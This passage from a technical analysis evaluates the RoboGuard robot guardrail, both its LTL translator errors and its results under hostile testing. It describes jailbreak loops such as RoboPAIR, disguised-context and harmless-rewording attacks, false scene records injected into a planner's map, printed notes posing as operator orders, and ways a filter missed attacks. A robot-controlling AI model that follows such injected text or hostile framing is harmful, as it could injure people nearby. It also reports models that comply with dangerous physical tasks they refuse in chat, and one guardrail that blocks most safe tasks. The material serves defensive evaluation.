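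SPINE plans in rounds, and Algorithm 1 restarts the automaton for each new plan, so a constraint triggered in one plan doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose a robot with an arm must not touch anyone after picking up a knife, and the translator produces G(grab(knife) → G¬touch(person)). The planner could propose grabbing the knife in one plan and touching a person in the next. Both plans would pass because neither contains both actions. The translator might prevent this if the updated map shows that the robot is holding the knife. Otherwise, the checker would have to keep the automaton's state between plans, which works only as long as φ_safe stays the same.

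### When the guarantee extends to the intended formula

Let L(φ) be the set of plans that satisfy a formula φ. The checker accepts exactly the plans in L(φ_safe). Now let φ* be the intended formula, meaning the constraints the designer would have wanted in this scene. The theorem's guarantee extends to φ* exactly when

L(φ_safe) ⊆ L(φ*)

The guarantee requires that every plan satisfying the generated formula, φ_safe, also satisfies the intended formula, φ*. If this holds, the checker accepts only plans the designer would accept. Otherwise, at least one plan satisfies φ_safe but violates φ*, and the checker will accept that plan if the planner proposes it. One such plan is enough to break a guarantee meant to cover every possible planner, because a hostile planner could propose it.

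The checker wrongly allows any plan in L(φ_safe) but outside L(φ*). It also wrongly refuses plans in L(φ*) but outside L(φ_safe), which makes the robot less useful but doesn't affect the guarantee. The two formulas therefore don't have to match exactly, as long as φ_safe is at least as strict as φ*.

A program can test the condition when both formulas exist. Spot's `contains` function takes two formulas and tests whether everything that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. A developer would give it φ* first and φ_safe second. However, φ* is hard to get, and a designer who had it for every scene wouldn't need a translator. The test is more practical for saved scenes, where experts can write φ* by hand.

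Experts can get φ* wrong too. Greenman and colleagues gave exercises to people at a research symposium on finite-sequence logics, including leading specialists. About a third of the answers were wrong when participants had to translate an English sentence into a formula.

The test also has to treat plans as finite. Any infinite sequence that satisfies the doorway rule with X also satisfies the version with F. But with Spot's weak X, a finite plan that ends in the doorway satisfies the X version and breaks the F version. If the designer intended the F version and the translator wrote the X version, a test on infinite sequences would approve a formula that lets the robot stop in the doorway.

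### Counting the plans in the parking lot

The parking-lot scene is small enough to count these sets. Leave out `map_region` and give the robot six actions: it can drive to any of the three regions, or inspect the bench, the person or the road sign. A three-step plan has one action at each step and can repeat actions, so there are 6³ = 216 possible plans. Suppose for now that the designer wants exactly two bans:

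φ* = G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1)

This leaves four permitted actions, so 4³ = 64 plans satisfy φ*.

If the translator leaves out the ban on `sidewalk_2`, the robot has five permitted actions and the checker accepts 5³ = 125 three-step plans. These include all 64 intended plans and another 61 that send the robot to the person at least once. The designer would have rejected almost half of the accepted plans. For ten-step plans, the same omission raises the share to 89%.

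These shares are not probabilities of harm, because a planner doesn't choose plans at random. Given an ordinary request, it may never propose one of the 61, but a user who wants to hurt someone will look for one and can use any of them.

Suppose the translator instead writes both bans and adds a third, against inspecting the bench. Three permitted actions remain, and the checker accepts 27 plans. All 27 satisfy φ*, so the guarantee still holds, but the checker rejects 37 harmless plans, including the one that would have found the user a seat.

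In the extreme case, the formula contradicts itself. If φ_safe contains both G¬goto(sidewalk_1) and F goto(sidewalk_1), no plan can satisfy it, so the checker rejects all 216. The condition L(φ_safe) ⊆ L(φ*) still holds, because L(φ_safe) is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Kim and colleagues warn that a model can cause this by turning several flexible safety rules into rigid formulas that contradict one another.

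### Extra prohibitions and extra obligations

If the translator adds an extra constraint ψ to φ_safe, then

L(φ_safe ∧ ψ) = L(φ_safe) ∩ L(ψ)

If the translator adds an extra prohibition as a separate constraint, the resulting set of allowed plans can't contain a plan that was missing from L(φ_safe). The prohibition can therefore stop the robot, but it can't permit anything new. If the translator instead rewrites an existing ban so that it applies only under some condition, the checker may accept more plans than before.

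Stopping a robot is usually the safer mistake, but a stationary robot can be dangerous too. If a robot is in a doorway and the formula forbids every other destination, it stays there and blocks the exit.

Extra obligations, which use F to require an action, also can't enlarge the set of accepted plans. If the translator adds `F goto(sidewalk_1)` to the two correct bans, the number of accepted plans falls from 64 to 37, and all 37 are harmless. But the robot can no longer comply by doing nothing. If the checker rejects a plan and returns φ_safe, staying in the parking lot violates that formula, so the robot has to go to `sidewalk_1` whether or not anyone asked it to.

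An obligation is more dangerous when a prohibition is also missing. Suppose the translator replaces the ban on `sidewalk_2` with F goto(sidewalk_2). The checker then accepts only the 61 plans that drive the robot to the person. The omission alone would already have wrongly allowed these plans, but the obligation also makes the checker reject every harmless one. Even a planner that nobody has attacked can then get a plan approved only by sending the robot to the person.

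Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, which compares RoboGuard with their own system. A malicious instruction disguised as a routine audit had the robot move a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet, which disables the detector. RoboGuard's translator banned the robot from switching the detector off but not from removing it. It also wrote a constraint that the detector, once grabbed, must end up on the closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it.

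In RoboGuard's published design, the translator doesn't see the user's instruction, so it is unclear how the attacker's destination got into the formula. Taheri and colleagues may have given their version of the translator more information than the original gets, or the model may have taken the shelf from the scene description. A designer who sees a user's goal in φ_safe should find out which explanation applies, because the first would mean that the translator isn't shielded from the user's instruction.

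### Five kinds of error

The next table shows how five kinds of error affect the six-action example. In each row, the translator has correctly written the ban on inspecting the person but made a mistake with the ban on `sidewalk_2`.

| Error | Written in place of the correct ban | Plans accepted | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing | 125 | 61 | 0 |
| Wrong object name | G¬goto(sidewalk_1) | 64 | 37 | 37 |
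| Reversed meaning | F goto(sidewalk_2) | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| Wrong timing | ¬goto(sidewalk_2) | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Action left uncovered | G¬goto(sidewalk_2), without G¬inspect(road_sign_1) | 64 | 37 | 0 |

The last row uses a stricter φ* that also bans inspecting the road sign, because that action takes the robot to the person.

A formula that names the wrong object can look as strict as the correct one. In the table, each formula accepts 64 plans, but only 27 plans satisfy both. If the wrong name isn't on the map, as in G¬goto(sidewalk_3), the robot can never break the ban. The effect is the same as leaving the rule out, although a reader who skims φ_safe will see a ban on a sidewalk.

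An "if, then" requirement can be empty in the same way. Kim and colleagues describe vacuous satisfaction, where a plan satisfies the requirement only because the "if" part never happens. If the doorway's name were misspelled in the "if" part of the doorway rule, every plan would satisfy the rule, including one in which the robot blocks the exit.

**Reversed meanings.** The clearest published example comes from Taheri and colleagues. An instruction told the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter, which was harmless, and to leave the oven running with its door open, which was a fire hazard. The translator should have stopped the robot from switching the oven on, or at least from leaving it on. It wrote:

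G¬switchoff(oven)

This formula forbids the robot from switching the oven off. The plan never did so, and the checker accepted all of it.

The dangerous plan passed because the translator left out the constraint the designer needed, so φ_safe did not forbid leaving the oven on. The reversed ban did not let the plan through, since a prohibition can't enlarge the set of accepted plans, but it would have blocked a later plan to turn the oven off.

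Taheri and colleagues repeatedly saw RoboGuard's translator produce incorrect formulas, and they traced every harmful plan that passed the guardrail to such an error. This is to be expected from Theorem III.2, because the checker enforces whatever formula it receives.

The formula in the table gets the timing wrong. The translator has left out the G, so the ban applies only to the first step and the robot can drive to the person at the second. Greenman and colleagues found that leaving out G, or assuming it was there when it wasn't, was among the most common mistakes people made with these logics.

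Timing errors are harder to see in rules with conditions. Taheri and colleagues give the example of a rule against touching a person while holding a knife. A literal translation is G(grab(knife) → ¬touch(person)), but this forbids nothing. Each step of a plan contains one call, so a step that grabs the knife can't also touch someone, and every plan satisfies the formula. G(grab(knife) → G¬touch(person)) is too strict, because the ban continues after the robot has put the knife down. If the counter is the only place where the robot can leave the knife, a correct version is:

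G(grab(knife) → (¬touch(person) W puton(knife, counter)))

With W ("weak until"), the robot may keep the knife for the rest of the plan as long as it touches no one. If the translator wrote U (ordinary "until") instead, the formula would also require the robot to put the knife on the counter before the plan ended, adding an obligation to a rule meant only as a prohibition. Greenman and colleagues' catalog of errors includes confusing these two operators, and at least one participant from the symposium did so.

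The formula G¬goto(sidewalk_2) blocks only one of the actions that can take the robot to `sidewalk_2`. As the parking-lot example showed, `map_region(sidewalk_2)` and `inspect(road_sign_1)` take it there too, so the formula doesn't enforce "never go to `sidewalk_2`".

With all three functions available, the designer needs four bans to keep the robot from choosing `sidewalk_2` as a destination:

G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬map_region(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) ∧ G¬inspect(road_sign_1)

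The translator has to account for the trip each of these calls involves and add another ban whenever the map links a new object to that stretch of sidewalk. A region with 30 objects would need 32 bans, and missing any one would leave a way in.

A shorter solution is to define a proposition such as at(sidewalk_2), which becomes true whenever a call takes the robot there. The translator then only has to write G¬at(sidewalk_2). The designer has to give the checker a correct list of which calls lead to which places, but can write and test it once for each function instead of relying on a language model to work it out in every scene. The list would still have to account for the regions the robot passes through on the way.

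The carbon monoxide detector example has the same error with a different pair of functions. The formula covered `switchoff`, the obvious way to disable the detector, but the robot could also disable it with `grab`. To prevent an outcome, a designer has to consider every function that could cause it.

### How small error rates add up

The guarantee fails if even one necessary constraint is missing, so a translator that rarely makes mistakes can still produce faulty formulas fairly often. If a scene needs n constraints and the translator misses each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one gap is:

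1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 constraints and a 1% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. Over ten such scenes, the chance that at least one formula has a gap rises to about 87%. To keep the risk for a single scene to 1%, the translator could miss each constraint only about once in 2,000 times.

The 1% is an illustration, and real errors are probably not independent. A model that doesn't recognize something as a hazard is likely to miss every constraint that depends on it. The chance of a gap in a 20-constraint scene would be 20% if the misses never happened together and 1% if they always did, but in the second case a formula with a gap would lack all 20 constraints.

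## Testing the guardrail with hostile instructions

A hostile user needs only one harmful plan that satisfies φ_safe. Attack tests measure how often an attacker finds one. RoboGuard's developers ran such tests on it, and four other teams have since rerun RoboGuard or compared it with other guardrails. The share of attacks that got past it ranges from 0% to 99%, depending on the details of the test.

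### How RoboPAIR builds an attack

Most of these tests use RoboPAIR, the automated method with which Robey and colleagues jailbroke three robots. It sets one language model to work on another:

1. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes an instruction for the planner.
2. The planner responds with a plan or a refusal.
3. A judge model scores how well the response serves the harmful goal.
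4. A syntax checker, also a language model, tests whether the plan uses commands that the robot accepts.
5. The attacker model reads the results and rewrites the instruction, and the loop starts again.

Huang and colleagues describe the syntax checker as the method's main innovation, because a harmful plan does nothing unless the robot can execute it. They add that the method requires a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a version that loops for ten rounds and uses GPT-4o as both the attacker and the judge, which scores each response from 1 to 10.

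A non-adaptive attack runs this loop against the planner alone, and the attacker model gets no feedback from the guardrail. An adaptive attack also includes the guardrail in the loop.

### The developers' own tests

RoboGuard's developers phrased seven harmful behaviors in ten ways each and tried all 70 instructions in three types of environment, for 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o translated the safety rules into formal constraints. Under non-adaptive RoboPAIR, the attack success rate was 92.3% without the guardrail and 2.3% with it, or roughly 194 and 5 trials.

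The developers then gave the attackers more information about the guardrail. The success rate was 2.5% for the adaptive attackers with the least information and 5.2% for those with the most. In 35 cases on a real robot, RoboGuard let no attack through.

All of these attackers rewrote the planner's instruction. The best informed could read the constraints, but none could write to the translator's input. The translator's rules and map had not been tampered with, so the plans that got through used gaps it had left on its own. The tests therefore measure the hazards that a translator misses without being manipulated, and don't estimate what would happen if someone altered the map, the function descriptions or the examples.

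The share of formulas that contain a gap could also be higher than the 5.2% attack success rate, because the test detects a gap only when an attack happens to use it. Suppose the translator in the parking-lot scene forgets the ban on `sidewalk_2`. An attacker who wants to photograph the person with `inspect` still fails, and the test records a success for the guardrail. A non-adaptive attacker will find a gap only by luck, because RoboPAIR optimizes the instruction for the planner and not for the checker.

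This also explains why reading the constraints helps an attacker, who no longer has to guess which actions the formula leaves uncovered. As attackers and planners become more capable, the attack success rate could rise toward the share of scenes with a usable gap, even if the translator stays the same.

### With and without step-by-step reasoning

RoboGuard's developers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it contributes. They removed the translator's chain-of-thought reasoning, so it wrote constraints without first working through the scene. They then also raised its temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

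| Translator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| Without it | 12.8% |
| Without it, at a higher temperature | 25.7% |

If each figure comes from 210 trials, the counts are 9, 27 and 54, and differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The figure in the first row is higher than the 2.3% in the main test, so these figures are best compared with one another.

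The ablation is good evidence that the translator determines how much protection RoboGuard gives. All three versions used the same checker and proof, and each enforced its φ_safe perfectly. The attack success rate still rose sixfold because φ_safe got worse.

An operator might shorten the translator's reasoning to save time or money and see no sign of a problem. The translator would still produce valid formulas, the checker would still accept and reject plans, and the theorem would still hold. Any change to the translator's model, instructions or settings is therefore a reason to repeat the attack tests.

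### An independent rerun

Taheri and colleagues reran RoboGuard while testing their own guardrail, RuleGraph. They took the 70 attack behaviors from the RoboGuard benchmark, generated the final prompts with RoboPAIR, and kept RoboGuard's functions and map style. They used GPT-4o at temperature 0 wherever a language model was needed. A language model labeled the resulting plans, and people verified the labels.

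Without a guardrail, 69 of the 70 attacks succeeded. With RoboGuard, four did, or 5.71%. The next test was a white-box attack, in which the attacker sees the system's internal workings. After each attempt, the attacker model received the map, the safety rules, the LTL formulas, the translator's reasons for them and a verdict on every action in the plan. With this information, seven of the 70 attacks succeeded, or 10.00%.

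Seven attacks also succeeded without this feedback when Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, replaced GPT-4o throughout. The planner changed along with the translator, so the result doesn't isolate the translator's contribution, but it suggests that RoboGuard's misses aren't peculiar to GPT-4o.

A fourth test used 97 longer instructions, most of which combined legitimate tasks with one attack. Taheri and colleagues set them in real building layouts and added hazardous objects. The robot had more functions than RoboGuard's usual robot, including opening, closing, grabbing and placing objects and switching appliances on and off. Nine attacks succeeded, or 9.28%. The length of the instructions may have contributed, but the robot's functions, the buildings and the attack methods had also changed.

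RoboGuard handled 16 of the 97 instructions correctly. Correct handling usually meant completing the legitimate part and leaving out the attack. Algorithm 1 accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, so it can't do this unless the planner has already left out the attack. The low score reflects reduced usefulness rather than 81 safety failures.

These samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals below show how far chance could have moved each result. They are exact binomial intervals, calculated from the published rates.

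| Test of RoboGuard | Harmful plans accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, non-adaptive | about 5 of 210 | 2.3% | 0.8–5.5% |
| Developers, best-informed attacker | about 11 of 210 | 5.2% | 2.6–9.2% |
| Developers, real robot | 0 of 35 | 0% | 0–10.0% |
| Taheri and colleagues, non-adaptive | 4 of 70 | 5.71% | 1.6–14.0% |
| Taheri and colleagues, white-box | 7 of 70 | 10.00% | 4.1–19.5% |
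| Taheri and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 7 of 70 | 10.00% | 4.1–19.5% |
| Taheri and colleagues, longer instructions | 9 of 97 | 9.28% | 4.3–16.9% |

The rerun's 5.71% and the developers' 2.3% are compatible, because their intervals overlap widely. In both studies the success rate rose when attackers could read the constraints. Neither increase is conclusive alone, but finding one in both studies makes a real effect more plausible.

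A result of zero needs particular care. If no attack succeeds in n trials, the upper end of the interval is the rate p at which such a clean run would still happen 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The results from the 35 real-robot cases are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 10.0%, so they don't show that RoboGuard works better on hardware than in the other tests. RuleGraph let none of the 70 benchmark attacks through, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.1%.

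The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because they treat every trial as independent. RoboGuard's translator doesn't see the instruction, so it writes the constraints for all ten phrasings of a behavior from the same rules and the same kind of map. If the ten always succeeded or failed together, the developers' 210 trials would be only as informative as 21 independent trials. Someone planning a new test would learn more about the translator from 70 different maps than from 70 wordings of a request.

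### The carbon monoxide detector

The carbon monoxide detector case comes from this rerun. The translator didn't ban grabbing the detector, and it required the detector, once grabbed, to end up on the closet shelf, just as the supposed audit had asked. Written as a formula, such a requirement would look like this:

G(grab(co_detector) → F puton(co_detector, closet_shelf))

The checker would accept the attacker's harmful plan, which satisfies the constraint, but reject a harmless plan that lifts the detector, dusts the outlet and puts the detector back. A single ban, G¬grab(co_detector), would have stopped the attack, because this robot has to grab an object before moving it.

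Taheri and colleagues don't say whether their translator was given the user's instruction, which would explain how the attacker's goal got into the formula. Their paper contains evidence for both possibilities. It describes RoboGuard as turning a set of safety rules into LTL for the current scene and doesn't mention the instruction, which suggests the translator didn't receive it. The explanation of the white-box result also fits that reading. It is that the attacker sees which conditions the formulas cover and steers the prompt toward a hazard they miss, which is easiest if the formulas don't change with the prompt. But a translator given the instruction, which mentioned an audit and a closet shelf, could easily have produced the requirement, just as SafePlan adopted moving the detector as its goal after its screening step accepted the request.

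The shelf could have come from the map. To keep anyone from leaving the detector on the floor, a translator might require the robot to put it on a surface, and the closet shelf may have been one of only a few surfaces on the map. The researchers added objects to these buildings to create hazards, so a scene might contain few objects beyond those its attack needs.

An experiment can settle whether the requirement comes from the map or the instruction. It would run the translator several times on the same map with no instruction in the input, then repeat the runs with the shelf renamed or a second shelf added. If the requirement still appears and uses the new name, it comes from the map. If it appears only when the instruction is present, the instruction reached the translator.

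If the translator was shielded from the hostile instruction, the rerun's figures of 5.71% and 10.00% are further estimates of how often attackers find gaps left by a model they haven't manipulated. If the instruction reached the translator, the attacker may have caused some of the wrong formulas, and the figures would describe a weaker design than the one RoboGuard's developers published. A team that reruns a guardrail can show which happened by publishing the translator's complete input for each failure.

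### Household tasks in simulation

RoboGuard fails much more often when other teams test it in new settings. Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails on 300 unsafe household instructions, covering ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and a simulated robot with 17 skills carried them out.

The tests used RoboPAIR and four other attacks. Three of the four come from a set called BadRobot. The first surrounds the request with an invented context, such as a fictional test environment. The second tells the planner to output action steps even if it refuses in words. The third rewrites the request in harmless-sounding language but keeps the physical action. The fourth attack, POEX, adds a short string of characters that a program has optimized on a smaller model.

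On average in the study, RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of unsafe episodes (the bypass rate). The simulated harm occurred in 23.85% of all unsafe episodes (the hazard success rate), compared with 47.74% for the unguarded robot.

Wang and colleagues credit this reduction to replanning, in which the guardrail reports a violation to the planner and asks for another plan. (Algorithm 1 as published has no such step.) But replanning can't help in an episode where the guardrail never intervened. If every intervention had prevented a harm, the harm rate would be the unguarded rate minus the share of episodes with an intervention. Interventions can't explain a rate lower than that.

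| Attack | Harm without a guardrail | RoboGuard never intervened | Lowest rate that interventions could explain | Harm observed with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRobot, invented context | 55.3% | 80.5% | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| BadRobot, steps despite refusal | 48.1% | 78.3% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| BadRobot, harmless rewording | 32.4% | 85.9% | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| POEX | 53.2% | 78.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
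| RoboPAIR | 49.7% | 87.0% | 36.7% | 29.4% |

The observed rate is below that limit for every attack. The mismatch is larger with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, as the planner. RoboGuard never intervened in 92.67% of those episodes, yet harm fell from 41.91% to 23.70%. Either the study counts some replanned episodes as bypasses, or the guarded setup changed the planner's behavior in a way unrelated to φ_safe. Until someone finds out which, the whole reduction can't be attributed to the constraints.

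The bypass rate is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't state which rules they gave RoboGuard or which model served as its translator. Rules such as "stay away from hazardous areas" suit a robot that drives outdoors. In a kitchen, a translator could apply them faithfully and still write no constraint about a metal dish in a microwave. A high bypass rate could therefore mean that the translator made errors, that the designer's rules didn't fit the setting, or both.

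RoboSafe, another guardrail in the same study, checks every action just before the robot performs it, using much stricter conditions generated by a language model. Harm fell to 5.75%, the lowest rate in the GPT-4o tests, so RoboSafe would look like the best of the six if judged on attack results alone. However, it also intercepted 91.00% of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.33% of them, down from 64.77% without a guardrail.

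### Rewording and lost adverbs

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that a politely worded harmful request completely defeated RoboGuard. The test paired 590 images of robot and driving scenes with harmful and harmless instructions. The target model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's model for robots.

Rewording succeeded in 444 of the 590 cases both without a defense and with RoboGuard. RoboPAIR succeeded in 332 cases (56%) without a defense and 212 (36%) with RoboGuard. Its success rate against RoboGuard ranged from 15% to 53% across the six image collections. Overall, a short reminder in the prompt that the model's decisions had real consequences did about as well as RoboGuard.

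Several features of the test limit what it shows about the translator. Yeke and colleagues used the default rules from RoboGuard's published code. They had another model produce a map from each image, so a hazard missing from the map never reached the translator. They also patched the code so that syntax errors in the LTL formulas wouldn't crash it. If such a patch discards a malformed formula, the robot continues without that constraint.

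The scoring rule favors RoboGuard because an attack counts as a success against the guardrail only if it also succeeded without a defense. RoboGuard can therefore never score worse than no defense.

The researchers also found that words such as "boiling" and "violently" sometimes disappeared when the planner turned an instruction into function calls. This happens because the robot's functions can't express those properties, not because the translator makes an error. If the robot has only one function for handing over a cup, a gentle handover and a dangerous one produce the same call, so no formula over those calls can allow one and forbid the other. A designer would have to add an argument for the missing property, such as force or temperature, before a translator could constrain it.

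### Unsafe requests without a jailbreak

Some unsafe commands get past the guardrail without any attack. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate and compares it with a GPT-4o version of RoboGuard on plainly worded commands. RoboGuard authorized 39 of 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of 83 safe ones.

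It authorized 28 of a further 30 simulated tasks, all of which were hazardous. These included all ten tasks in which the robot lacked a critical piece of information, such as what a bottle contained, and all ten in which the action itself was harmless but left a danger behind. It stopped only two of the ten in which the hazard arose from a combination of action, object and person.

These figures may not describe RoboGuard as designed. Obi and colleagues write that every system received the task command, and they describe RoboGuard as testing "pre-authored" rules against each command. The original RoboGuard generates its constraints for each scene and tests plans rather than commands. If the comparison used a fixed set of constraints, it left out the translator.

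The problem shown by the two groups of ten is still worth testing. If the translator's only information about `bottle_1` is that it is in the fridge, it can't determine whether the bottle holds water or bleach, and RoboGuard gives it no way to request more information. It must either impose a ban that blocks an ordinary errand or leave a gap that might let the robot deliver poison.

### Newer models

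GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might write better constraints. None of these studies reports using a late-2026 frontier model as RoboGuard's translator. The closest evidence is about models that controlled a robot directly.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, five dangerous tasks. One task, stabbing a baby doll, was openly harmful. The other four had ordinary-sounding instructions, such as putting a lithium power bank in water or putting a can, which held compressed air, on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot through its cameras. Six of the models also controlled the physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

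Missing information explains only part of the drop. Sun and colleagues told the models in text that they controlled a robot, listed the objects and asked for a plan. The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 attempts and the power bank task in 68 of 70. When they had the same list but actually controlled the simulated robot, they never refused either task. On the physical robot, the models complied in 174 burner trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though they cite these dangers when asked in text.

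A translator's task is closer to the text condition than to the control condition, because the translator reads a list of objects and writes sentences in logic. The developers also tell it to look for hazards, which should help. But it has to identify the danger before anyone proposes the action. The models in the text condition had already read a request to heat the can, while a translator's input shows only that a can and a burner are in the same room.

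Both hazards depend on knowing what an object is, so they would make a simple test of a new translator, with no robot or attacker needed. A tester would give the model the safety rules, the robot's functions and the list of objects, then check whether φ_safe keeps the can off the burner and the power bank out of the water. Repeating the test with harmless objects, such as an empty pan and a ceramic cup, would show whether the translator recognized the hazards or banned everything.

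## Testing whether text in the scene can change the constraints

The attacks on RoboGuard described so far all went through the user's instruction. An attacker could instead place text in the scene, which might reach the translator through the map and cause it to drop a constraint, reverse one or add an unnecessary one.

No published study appears to test whether text in the scene can change the constraints a model writes. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers attacked planners through printed notes, speech, sensor readings and map records. Some of these planners read a text description of the scene much like the one the translator reads.

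### Injected instructions and false facts

Text on the map can make a formula wrong by acting as an instruction or by stating a false fact. Suppose the description of `sidewalk_2` contains an order to ignore that region. Following that order would be a mistake by the translator, because `person_1` is still standing there. But if a label falsely identifies the person as a statue, the formula can be wrong even when the translator makes no mistake.

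A tester can tell whether the translator or the map is at fault by asking what an expert would write from the same map if they took every factual statement on it as true. The translator is at fault if the expert would keep a constraint that the translator dropped. If the expert would drop it too, the map is at fault, and a better translator wouldn't help.

Some text is worded as a fact but serves only to relax a rule, such as a note that a safety officer has cleared an area for robots. An expert might accept the note if it came from the site's own database but ignore it if it were on a sheet of paper taped to a wall. The wording could be identical in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether to accept the note.

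*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes software that labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or the camera. A policy lists which sources may change which parts of the mission. Text seen by the camera can serve as an observation, but it can't change a delivery address. In 240 trials, two planners followed an injected change to the mission a total of 109 times, and the software rejected every resulting action.

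This works for a delivery address because an authorized person has already approved one. A translator can't ignore camera input entirely, because its constraints are supposed to depend on the scene.

An injected instruction can also become a false statement before it reaches the translator. In an example from *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026), text on a whiteboard in a suburban street leads an image-reading model to describe the street as a library. That model has followed an instruction, but a translator that read its description would receive only a false statement about the location. In their threat analysis, Nagaraja and colleagues describe a related change, in which something in the camera image becomes a natural-language instruction to the next model. To find out which component failed, a tester has to save the text that each model received.

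### False records in the planner's map

The most relevant experiments tested environment state-text injection (ESTI), an attack that puts false records into the scene description a planner reads. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can change a few existing records related to the attack's goal. These may cover an object's properties or position, what the robot can do with it, the stage of the task, or feedback on the robot's last action.

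The attacker can't change the user's instruction, the planner, the robot's software or the physical scene, and can't add a separate command. The false records must keep the original format and refer only to objects and actions that exist. The study doesn't explain how the attacker gains access to the records, so its success rates apply only once the false text is in place.

The researchers ran each task under three conditions. The clean condition used the original scene description, the control condition added harmless text of similar length and style, and the attack condition used the false records. They used three simulated settings: ProgPrompt, which writes household plans as short programs; VoxPoser, which controls a robot arm; and AI2-THOR, an interactive home.

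They counted an attack as a planning-level success if the plan adopted the attacker's goal, and as an execution-level success if the simulated robot achieved that goal. Both success rates include only tasks that the robot completed in the clean condition. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, the robot completed 69% of the tasks in that condition in AI2-THOR but only 25% in VoxPoser.

For comparison, the researchers also wrote the same goals as commands and put them in the same place. The table gives averages over the three settings. The command-like figures for GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus are calculated from the published results for each setting.

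| Planner | Command-like text: planning | False records: planning | False records: execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.49% | 99.12% | 45.75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.2% | 79.06% | 46.44% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 34.2% | 97.04% | 47.77% |

Execution rates are lower than planning rates because a robot may be unable to reach an object or carry out a step. Planning rates are the better comparison for a translator, because its output takes effect as soon as the checker loads the formula. But someone can get hurt only if the planner also proposes a dangerous plan that the formula fails to rule out.

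GPT-5.6-luna's lower planning average comes mainly from AI2-THOR, where false records changed 47.62% of its plans, compared with more than 90% in each of the other settings. The researchers also tried ESTI on a humanoid robot, which left its patrol route and walked toward a computer. They typed the scene description by hand, so this demonstration didn't test whether the robot's cameras could have produced the false text.

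### Why filters for commands miss false records

The planner may ignore a command on the map if it detects that the command conflicts with the user's instruction. A false record creates no such conflict, because it changes what seems to be the right way to carry out the instruction, not the instruction itself. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for bread and the robot picks up a tomato because the altered records have led the planner to the wrong object.

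The false records worked more often when they fitted the rest of the map. In one experiment, the full attack changed 100% of the plans. The rate fell to 37.50% when the researchers no longer kept the altered records consistent with one another, and to 12.50% when they no longer matched the false text to a suitable type of record. An attacker who can change one description but not the `person_1` label, such as a user who tries to reach the map through `inspect`, may therefore succeed less often.

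A filter that looks for commands would find few in such records. To catch these records, software would have to compare their statements with another source, such as a second camera or an earlier map.

Filters can miss commands too. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a filter that searches messages for suspicious words and patterns, then sends doubtful ones to a language model for a decision. It stopped all the known attacks. When Dorzhiev disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each 30 times, 58 of 570 attempts got through. All 58 came from two messages, one with a synonym missing from the word list and one with its letters separated by hyphens. Both passed the word search, so the language model never examined them.

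Much of this filter's success came from a rule that blocks any message naming both of the robot's destinations. That rule would be useless on a scene graph, which lists every region the robot knows.

### When command-like text succeeds

A study of printed notes found nearly the opposite of the ESTI results. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three colored baskets. They placed one of 20 misleading notes in view and asked an image-reading model to plan a sorting task. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

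Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked most often. The latter succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the task.

The two studies differ in how the text reached the planner. In the ESTI tests, it was part of the scene description, which the planner was supposed to rely on. In the other study, it was visibly on a piece of paper on the table, and the task already specified the right basket or the rule for choosing it. A sign near a RoboGuard robot would also start as a piece of paper, but once an image-reading model has summarized it and the mapping software has stored the summary, the translator may have no way to tell that summary from the robot's own observations.

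In the same study, notes that proposed a different sorting rule had no effect when the task only told the robot where to put a fruit, but when the task stated the sorting rule, they succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o, 38% with Gemini and 6% with Qwen. A translator always works from stated rules, so text that appears to amend a rule may be more dangerous to it than text that orders an action.

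In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note it had followed. RoboGuard's translator also gives a reason for each constraint, so a tester should search those reasons for references to text in the scene. If the translator leaves out a constraint, though, it may not give a reason.

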